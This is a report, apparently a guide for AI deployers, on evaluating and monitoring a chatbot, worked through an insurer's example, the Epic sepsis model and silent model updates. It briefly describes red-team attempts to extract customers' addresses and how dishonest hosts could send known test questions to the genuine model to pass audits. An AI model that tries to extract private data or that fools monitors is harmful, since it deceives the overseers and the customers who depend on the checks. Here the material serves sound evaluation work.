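The confidence bounds apply to the kind of question that the insurer sampled. According to NIST's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a wider confidence interval because the fixed set is a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population.

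The insurer mostly needs an estimate of generalised accuracy, since its customers will ask questions that were not in the test. Running each question several times can make this estimate more precise, but it doesn't replace a varied set of questions. Keller and colleagues also use a more elaborate statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. This model often gives narrower intervals and can help find faulty questions, but it requires more assumptions. An insurer testing one chatbot may not need it.

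The simplest way to make the test questions resemble real ones is to take a random sample of past messages. If claims handlers write the questions, they may include too many cases they find interesting and misjudge which ones are hard for a chatbot. On a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty ratings and the actual difficulty for 22 language models.

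The mix of topics can greatly change the overall error rate. In the insurer's test, the chatbot failed 30 per cent of the questions on lapsed policies and about 1 per cent of the others. If 3 per cent of real conversations are about lapsed policies, the overall error rate would be about 1.9 per cent. If 15 per cent are, it would be about 5.4 per cent. The insurer can test more questions on a risky topic, as long as it weights the results by how often customers raise each topic.

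Red teaming can show that a failure exists, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Suppose attackers make 600 attempts to get another customer's address from the chatbot and succeed 12 times. One success is enough to disprove a claim that the chatbot never reveals an address. But the 2 per cent success rate doesn't tell us how many ordinary conversations leak one, because ordinary customers don't behave like attackers. A fortnight of failed attacks wouldn't give an upper bound on the failure rate either, since the next attacker may try something new.

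A skilled attacker might take an hour to find a prompt that would never appear among 100,000 ordinary messages. The insurer could use the random sample to estimate how often normal customers get bad answers, and the red team's findings to decide what to fix.

Mohiuddin gives "1 critical per 5K runs" as an example of how a tester might report results from simulated conversations. Even if those runs were independent and realistic, one critical failure in 5,000 would be consistent with a true rate of almost one in 1,000. Language models usually write the simulated messages, so an insurer should compare them with real ones before relying on the rate.

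### Choosing the threshold

These calculations don't determine what failure rate the insurer should accept, and their 95 per cent confidence level is only a convention. At 99 per cent, the upper bound after *n* tests without a failure would be about 4.6/*n*, and the insurer would need about 50 per cent more tests to make the same claim.

The insurer could compare the chatbot with the people who do the job now, but the International Network notes that such baselines should themselves be statistically robust. If claims handlers got 4 of 100 questions wrong, their true error rate could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 9.8 per cent, so the chatbot's 3 per cent would not show that it was better. An average also does not show what kinds of mistake each makes, and the insurer may reasonably prefer handlers who sometimes give the wrong excess to a chatbot that sometimes invents an exclusion.

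Some organisations will have to settle for less evidence than they would like. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide partly for deployers, suggests automated benchmarks may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, but says they can't meet every evaluation objective. A small firm could use a benchmark to rule out the worst options and spend its experts' time on the failures that would hurt customers most.

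Suppose the insurer expects 20,000 conversations a year and its chatbot has passed all 300 independent tests. The chatbot could still give 200 customers a wrong answer each year. If the errors are about office hours, the insurer may accept them. If the chatbot wrongly tells customers that they have no cover, the insurer could run 3,000 tests, which would lower the figure to 20 if the chatbot passed them all. It could also have a claims handler confirm every refusal of cover, which may well be cheaper and could protect some customers from mistakes that the test questions missed.

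## What can only the deployer measure once the system is in use?

After launch, the chatbot answers customers' questions instead of the insurer's test questions, and claims handlers decide how closely to check its proposals. Weeks later, the insurer learns whether each claim was valid. The model developer may see the text that passes through its interface, but it doesn't have the customer's policy, the handler's decision or the claims record. If the chatbot tells a customer that the policy covers a leak, and a loss adjuster then finds an exclusion, only the insurer can match the adjuster's finding to the chatbot's answer.

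*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what practitioners find difficult about this work. NIST released it in March 2026 as AI 800-4, and it draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Its main purpose is to record problems, so it gives deployers few methods and no thresholds.

### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a question. The table applies them to the insurer.

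| Category | Question | What the insurer can count | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong answers in a random sample of conversations | Errors that its own graders also miss |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages, response times and cost per conversation | What went wrong on the model developer's computers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Overrides, time spent on each review, and requests to speak to a person | What customers understood, and why some gave up |
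| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Blocked prompts and unusual tool calls | Successful attacks that looked like ordinary use |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Conversations that lack a required notice | Staff who use other chatbots on personal accounts |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Claims opened and paid, by age or region | Harm spread across many insurers |

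Some of these counts need preparation. The chatbot's filter, document search and claims system may each keep a separate log, and Rao and colleagues list this fragmentation as a common barrier. If all the logs record the same identifier for each conversation, the insurer can trace a wrong answer back to the search that produced it.

Large-scale impacts are the hardest to count, because a harm may be spread over thousands of people and invisible in any single case. If the chatbot's tone discouraged a few older customers from claiming, for example, no individual conversation would look wrong. The insurer could compare the share of older customers who open a claim before and after launch, but a mild winter could also change that share.

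Rao and colleagues suggest that human-factors monitoring may be relatively underexplored. It made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and it produced a wider range of problems than the other categories. This is modest evidence, since it reflects what participants chose to discuss. There are many experiments on people working with AI, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Much less is known about staff doing their ordinary jobs.

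The workshops also left open who should do the monitoring. Participants asked who is responsible for fixing incidents, who can act on a finding, and how to avoid leaving the checking to users. It would be sensible to divide the work by what each party can see. The model developer can look for misuse across all its customers, while the insurer can check answers against its own policies. The two could then set out in a contract who tells whom, and how quickly.

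### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had evaluated it properly.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 per cent.

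The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The Epic model had an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

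Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent) with the alert threshold set at a score of 6. It still raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays, and only about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Doctors had already recognised many of the cases the model missed. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60 per cent of those 1,709 patients received timely antibiotics. Among patients whose treatment was late, the model missed about 680 and flagged 183. It therefore flagged only about one in five of the patients who most needed an alert.

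Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and treated it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

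Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the alert level was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Hospitals do need to choose their own alert levels, but a higher level would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases, and changing the level doesn't affect the AUC.

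A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients suggested that the model relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

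Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations of the first version. Epic (2021) cites an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. Even a weak predictor may help if staff respond well to it, so a hospital should measure treatment times as well as the model's accuracy.

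Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it did better than the first version at every site. But to catch 60 per cent of cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients with sepsis or give its staff too many alerts. At the thresholds that caught 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.

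More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. None of these evaluations required access to the model's workings. The hospitals already had the scores and the patients' records, but they needed people with the time and skill to compare the two.

### Measuring human oversight

The insurer requires a claims handler to confirm every refusal of cover before the customer sees it. To find out whether this process control works, the insurer has to measure the share of wrong refusals that the handlers stop.

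*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little effect. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to disagree with the system. The insurer can check some of this from its own records. If a careful review takes four minutes and the median handler spends 20 seconds, the handlers are probably clicking "approve" without reviewing carefully.

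*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, since a reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing. Suppose the chatbot proposes 1,000 refusals, 40 of them wrong, and the handlers override 30. If all 30 were wrong, the handlers caught 75 per cent of the errors. If only 12 were wrong, they caught 30 per cent and also reversed 18 correct refusals. The override rate is 3 per cent in both cases, so someone has to reread a sample of the approved and overridden proposals to tell which case applies.

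A supervisor can measure the catch rate more directly by planting refusals known to be wrong in the handlers' queue and counting how many the handlers stop. If they catch 36 out of 45, the catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 66 to 89 per cent. The planted cases should resemble the chatbot's real mistakes, and the software must prevent them from reaching customers. The planted cases should be fairly rare, because handlers who expect an error in every third case will read more carefully than usual. Staff should know that the checks happen, but not which cases are planted.

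Experiments with planted errors show how badly people can do when reviewing AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The AI was simulated and made many errors, so these figures don't predict results in a real clinic, but they show that experience alone is not enough protection.

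The direction of the error may matter too. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which education experts revised deliberately wrong scores on student work, having been told that either a person or an AI had assigned them. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22 per cent further from the correct one if they were told it came from an AI. The label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient. In insurance, an unfair refusal is comparable to a harsh mark, which is a good reason to plant unfair refusals.

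The design of the review screen can also discourage corrections. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures from company reports, which they were told an AI had extracted. Workers accepted more wrong figures if rejecting one meant they had to supply the right one. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If the insurer's handlers can approve a refusal with one click but have to write a letter to reverse it, they may let more bad refusals through.

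### Comparing people, AI and both together

A handler who catches most of the chatbot's errors may also introduce new ones. To find out whether the review helps overall, the insurer has to compare the results of handlers alone, the chatbot alone, and the two together.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

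Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this can happen.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. On the hotel reviews, people may have overruled the AI when it was right.

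Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and the results were similar. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the data can't show that this division was the cause.

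A trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, shows why it matters to test the model alone as well as physicians with and without it. Physicians who could use a language model had a median score of 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, and those who couldn't had 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A hospital that compared only the two groups of physicians might have concluded that the model was of little use.

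Giving reviewers feedback may help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its suggestions but participants got no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the estimate was uncertain and no study had varied the feedback experimentally. The insurer could easily try this by showing handlers which planted errors they had missed.

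To make its own comparison, the insurer could take 300 settled claims and have each handler decide half alone and half with the chatbot's proposal. It would also run the chatbot by itself on all 300. If the chatbot alone did best, the insurer might still keep the handlers for refusals, because they may catch the errors that would hurt customers most. It should then count those errors separately.

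### When the right answer comes late or never

Many of these measurements need ground truth, which may take a long time to arrive. The insurer learns within a few weeks whether a claim was valid, but may wait decades to find out whether its life insurance tool set the right premiums. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, a hospital could check how well it predicts five-day survival. The insurer could count the chatbot customers who ask the same question again within a week. Some of them will have forgotten the answer, so the count can prompt an investigation but can't replace the claims record.

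A deployer can observe other outcomes only for the cases that the system selects. Suppose a fraud model flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and investigators find that 30 of them are fraudulent. The insurer pays the other 900 without investigating, so it doesn't know how many frauds the model missed. If it investigates 90 of those claims at random and finds two frauds, it can estimate that about 20 of the 900 are fraudulent. The model would then have caught 30 of about 50 frauds, or about 60 per cent. Because the sample contains so few frauds, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 85 per cent.

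The chatbot has the same problem with refusals. A customer who wrongly hears that the policy doesn't cover the damage may never claim, and no record will show that the insurer should have paid. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the 2026 sepsis study. Their definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out any patient whose sepsis nobody treated.

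Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If doctors treat a patient because a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure, and the treatment works, the prediction will look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this as a model becoming a victim of its own success. A sepsis alert may instead make the model look more accurate than it is, by prompting a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. One remedy is to run the model for a while without showing staff its scores, but this isn't acceptable if patients already depend on the alerts.

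### Complaints and conversation logs

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they don't show how common those faults are. Participants at NIST's workshops said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Others don't report a problem because it takes too much effort or because they don't know they can.

The insurer's complaints will tend to overrepresent false promises of cover relative to false refusals, even though both can cost the customer the same amount. A customer who is told that the policy covers a leak, and then has the claim refused, knows that something went wrong and has good reason to complain. A customer whom the chatbot wrongly tells that the leak isn't covered may believe it. A fall in complaints also may not mean fewer errors, because the insurer may have moved the complaints form to a less visible page.

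Reading a random sample of conversations avoids this bias but intrudes on customers' privacy. A customer might explain that the house was empty because her husband was in a rehabilitation clinic, and software that removes names and phone numbers would leave that sentence in. Rao and colleagues point out that times and details of activity can identify someone even when names are removed. Removing more detail protects customers better, but it may remove facts that a grader needs, such as how long the house was empty.

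The insurer can reduce the intrusion by limiting who reads the sample, deleting it after a fixed period and telling customers that staff may review their conversations. It may not be allowed to share the logs with the model developer or an outside tester, because sharing personal data can require the customer's consent. If it buys the chatbot ready-made, it should agree on access to the logs before signing, since the vendor may have promised its other clients not to share logs.

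### A monitoring plan for the insurer

Suppose the chatbot handles about 1,700 conversations a month and proposes to refuse cover in 200 of them. A small plan could have five measures. The thresholds are examples.

| Measure | Source | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 random conversations a month, graded by handlers against the policy | 12 or more wrong | Find the affected topics and send them to handlers until someone has fixed the fault |
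| Planted errors caught | 15 wrong refusals a month in the handlers' queue | Fewer than 36 of 45 caught in a quarter | Check workloads and the review screen, and require a second handler for refusals |
| False promises of cover | Settled claims, matched with earlier conversations | More than 2% of claims refused after the chatbot had said the policy covered them | Correct the source of the error and review the affected claims |
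| False refusals | Independent review of 50 random confirmed refusals a month | One wrong refusal; two in a month | After one, contact the customer and look for similar cases; after two, stop the chatbot proposing refusals |
| Complaints | Complaint forms and call-centre notes | One credible report of a serious error, or three about the same topic in a month | Read the conversations and search the logs for others like them |

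The first threshold, 12 wrong answers in 200, allows for chance. If the true error rate stays at 3 per cent, the insurer should expect about six wrong answers in 200, and would see 12 or more in only about 2 per cent of months. If the rate rose to 8 per cent, the count would reach the threshold in about 88 per cent of months, but a rise to 5 per cent would do so in only about 30 per cent. To help catch smaller changes, the insurer should also look at the total for each quarter.

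The review of refusals covers few cases each month, but the results can be pooled. Fifty results with no false refusals in one month put an upper bound of 6 per cent on the rate of false refusals, while 600 in a year lower it to 0.5 per cent, provided that the chatbot and the handlers' work haven't changed much over the year. A year's results may also be enough to compare large groups of customers, such as those over and under 65.

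If grading a conversation takes five minutes and reviewing a refusal takes 20, these two measures would take about 33 hours a month, or most of one handler's working week. A firm that can't spare this time could review fewer ordinary conversations and keep the checks on refusals. After an alarm, the insurer would still have to work out whether its customers, its documents or the model had changed, and detecting a change in the model needs a separate test.

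## How can a deployer tell that the model behind a service has changed?

The insurer rents its language model, so the host can change the model without changing the name the insurer uses in its requests. With ordinary software, a company usually sees a new version number, tests the update and decides when to adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a hosted language model can change without any of these steps. The insurer has to compare the model's answers over time to notice a change.

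The insurer can test the model separately from the rest of the chatbot by sending it the same questions and policy clauses each time, directly through the API. These requests don't involve customers or the document search, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the model or its host.

### What can change behind the same name

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects how a system behaves and the provider doesn't disclose it. The table gives examples of changes made while the name stayed the same, some of which were disclosed. The examples come from *Silent Updates*, *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

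| What can change | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months | Abraham and Bucknall |
| Routing | Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Facchini |
| Compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory | Only one of seven hosting companies stated the precision at which it ran each model | Abraham and Bucknall |
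| Hidden prompt | Three times in 2025, users of X received a version of the Grok chatbot with an altered system prompt | Chauvin and colleagues |
| Filter | In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and the same weights | Facchini |

A model's behaviour may change even when its dated version name stays the same. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. Both rounds used the same prompts, with 5,400 requests each. The overall pattern of bias differed significantly between the two rounds. For example, the advantage for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth.

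None of the individual changes was significant under Facchini's strictest test, and the 2025 records don't independently confirm which model answered. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for any particular bias. Still, New York's hiring law lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year, and a model could change in this way within that year.

### Faults that the developer's own tests missed

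Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers, it affected 16 per cent in the worst hour. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the system drop the most probable next word.

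Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company investigated after user complaints kept increasing. A customer's tests could easily have missed it too, because with 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, only two or three of 300 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers. The effects also depended on where customers bought access, and on Amazon's Bedrock service the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent.

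Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a different set of problems, in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the new line, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3 per cent drop. These changes affected the product but not the API, so tests of the model through the API would have missed them.

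### Rerunning a fixed set of questions

A regression set is a fixed collection of questions that a deployer reruns to check that the system can still do what it did before. Rerunning it requires only the access that a customer has. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building the set from core tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or the main documents change. The deployer looks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks and signs of bias. The answers don't have to match the earlier ones word for word.

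The insurer won't know to run the test after an unannounced change, so it also needs to run it regularly, such as once a week. The test should include questions about behaviour that the insurer never asked for but has come to rely on. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that requirements missing from the prompt were almost twice as likely as stated ones to be met much less often after a model update. Answers became 14 per cent less likely to mention customer support between two versions of GPT-4o released in the same year. The insurer's chatbot may always have given the claims phone number without being told to, and a new version might stop doing so.

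The insurer also needs to know how much the answers vary when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version's answers differed on 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of repeated questions. At those rates, about 8 or 21 of the insurer's 300 answers would change by chance. The insurer can measure its own rate by running the set twice on the same day.

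### Comparing old and new answers in pairs

When the insurer has both the old and new versions, it should ask them the same questions and compare the two answers to each. For example, it could run its 300 questions on both versions and have claims handlers grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 279 | 12 |
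| Old version wrong | 3 | 6 |

The score has fallen from 291 to 282, or from 97 to 94 per cent. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 15 questions on which the grade changed. If the versions were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is:

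2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three heads in 15 tosses. The result of 3.5 per cent is below the usual 5 per cent cutoff, so the insurer has fairly good evidence that the new version is worse on questions like these. Treating the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of 300 questions would have given about 8 per cent. Pairing helps because both versions answer the same easy and hard questions.

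The insurer should run both versions again for this comparison. If it used only questions that the old version had once answered correctly, random variation could only show up as new errors, so even an unchanged model would seem to get worse.

A model can also change without its score changing. If the new version corrected all nine old errors and made nine new ones, it would still score 97 per cent and McNemar's test would show no difference, even if all nine new errors were about lapsed policies. The insurer should therefore read the answers that changed and compare their number, here 18, with the number that normally change between two runs of the same version.

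*RADE* (2026) proposes a similar count of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from answering a question to passing it to a person. This takes little work because nobody has to grade the answers, but it misses answers that change from right to wrong while the type of outcome stays the same. *RADE* also recommends adding new questions alongside the fixed set.

If an LLM judge grades the answers, the same version of the judge should grade both sets, because an update can change the judge too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. It reported a regression rate, which reflects judgements that the older version got right and the newer one got wrong. The rate was 6.7 per cent for the move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, even though results improved overall, and 22.6 per cent for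 the move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0.

### Testing whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution

A deployer who only grades answers as right or wrong will miss changes that don't affect correctness. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text itself, testing whether a service's answers come from the same probability distribution as answers from a reference, such as the model's published weights or the same service at an earlier date.

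The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both sources. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two have the same token. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.) The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

similarity within the old answers + similarity within the new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new

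Suppose two old answers match at 20 positions on average, two new answers at 22, and an old and a new answer at only 15. The statistic is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15), or 12. If the model hadn't changed, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To judge whether 12 is unusually large, the program shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic of 12 or more.

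With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against compressed models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It was much worse at detecting the mildest compression. It nearly always distinguished one model from another, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, which it told apart about three-quarters of the time.

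In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and found that 11 (35 per cent) differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1. Some services differed from the published weights by more than a different model would have. A difference doesn't always mean worse answers, and on programming tasks its size was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy.

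Even if the developer doesn't release the model's weights, the insurer can use the test by saving 250 short answers from the API when it approves the chatbot and comparing later answers with those. It must use the same settings each time, including temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that needs fewer tokens. It uses prompts for which two or more next tokens are equally likely. Even a small change to the model can make one of them more likely than the others, so the tester only has to watch which one appears. The method needs only the text of the answers and costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones.

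### Tracking token probabilities

Some interfaces also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens, usually as logarithms. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. The 2025 method from Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method averages them over several replies and uses a permutation test to compare two periods.

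In experiments on small open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues.

The researchers monitored 189 services hourly over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. Nobody has confirmed what changed. Of the four companies the researchers contacted about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to share details.

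Only 23 per cent of the working services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned token probabilities. In March 2025 OpenAI's API did and Anthropic's did not, according to Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

### Detecting a deliberate substitution

A host can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. This is a greater concern when the insurer buys access through a reseller rather than from the model's developer. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name only the model family they belonged to, and that a hidden prompt could make them claim to be something else. Software trained to recognise models by their writing style did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals.

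A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The insurer should therefore keep its regression set private and make the questions look like ordinary traffic.

If the genuine model has open weights, a tester can run a copy and compare it with the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that ranks the service's answer among answers from the genuine model. If the two models are the same, the service's answer should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

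Partial substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, covers hosts that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Honest hosts also configure models differently, which can look like substitution. When the company allowed for this, adapted versions of the two earlier text-based tests never detected a 10 per cent substitution with 200 requests. The company's own method measures how unlikely each answer is under the genuine model, adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers, and counts those that still look unusual. It detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but almost never in one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model.

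*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test from Gao and colleagues to compare unofficial "shadow APIs" with the official models. It cautions that a pass applies only to the answers tested, so passing doesn't prove that a provider is honest.

### From an alarm to a cause

These methods can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but not why. New weights, a new filter and a faulty server could each produce the same wrong answer about burst pipes. The insurer can narrow down the cause by checking its own recent changes, sending the same questions to the model through another host, and asking the developer. Until it finds the cause, it can send questions on the affected topics to claims handlers.

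The tests can also miss changes that their questions don't cover. A regression set about home insurance won't show that a model has become worse at reading Polish. The insurer can reduce this risk by adding questions from recent conversations and keeping the old ones for comparison.

Frequent testing causes false alarms. With a 5 per cent cutoff, weekly tests would produce two or three a year even if the model never changed. The insurer could repeat the test after each alarm and act only if the second test also indicates a change, unless the first test revealed something dangerous.

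### Pinned versions and retirement

Pinning means requesting a specific version of a model instead of a general name, or alias, that the host can redirect to newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers they examined gave their models versioned names, but only five documented versions that customers could pin. Two published a list showing which version each alias stood for. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. The hosting company Replicate shows that part of this is possible by identifying each deployment with a code calculated from its contents.

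Pinning protects the insurer from most planned upgrades, but other parts of the service can still change. According to Facchini, Anthropic's promise of fixed versions excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of the same model. The insurer should record both the version it requested and the version name returned with each answer. The host supplies the returned name, so it doesn't prove which model answered, but a mismatch would reveal a redirect that the host had disclosed in that name.

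The insurer uses change notices to decide when to run extra tests, but these notices cover new models better than changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine developers kept a public changelog, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety.

Providers eventually retire pinned versions. Anthropic promises on its *Model deprecations* page to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It warns that requests to a retired model will fail. OpenAI gave notice on 1 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Fine-tuned versions are shut down at the same time as the model they are based on, so an insurer that had fine-tuned a retiring model would have to train and test a replacement.

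A host can give less notice than its policy suggests. Facchini found that OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model when their general policies stated six. A contract may secure longer notice. Users of finished products may get less. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave the API unchanged for the time being (OpenAI, 2026).

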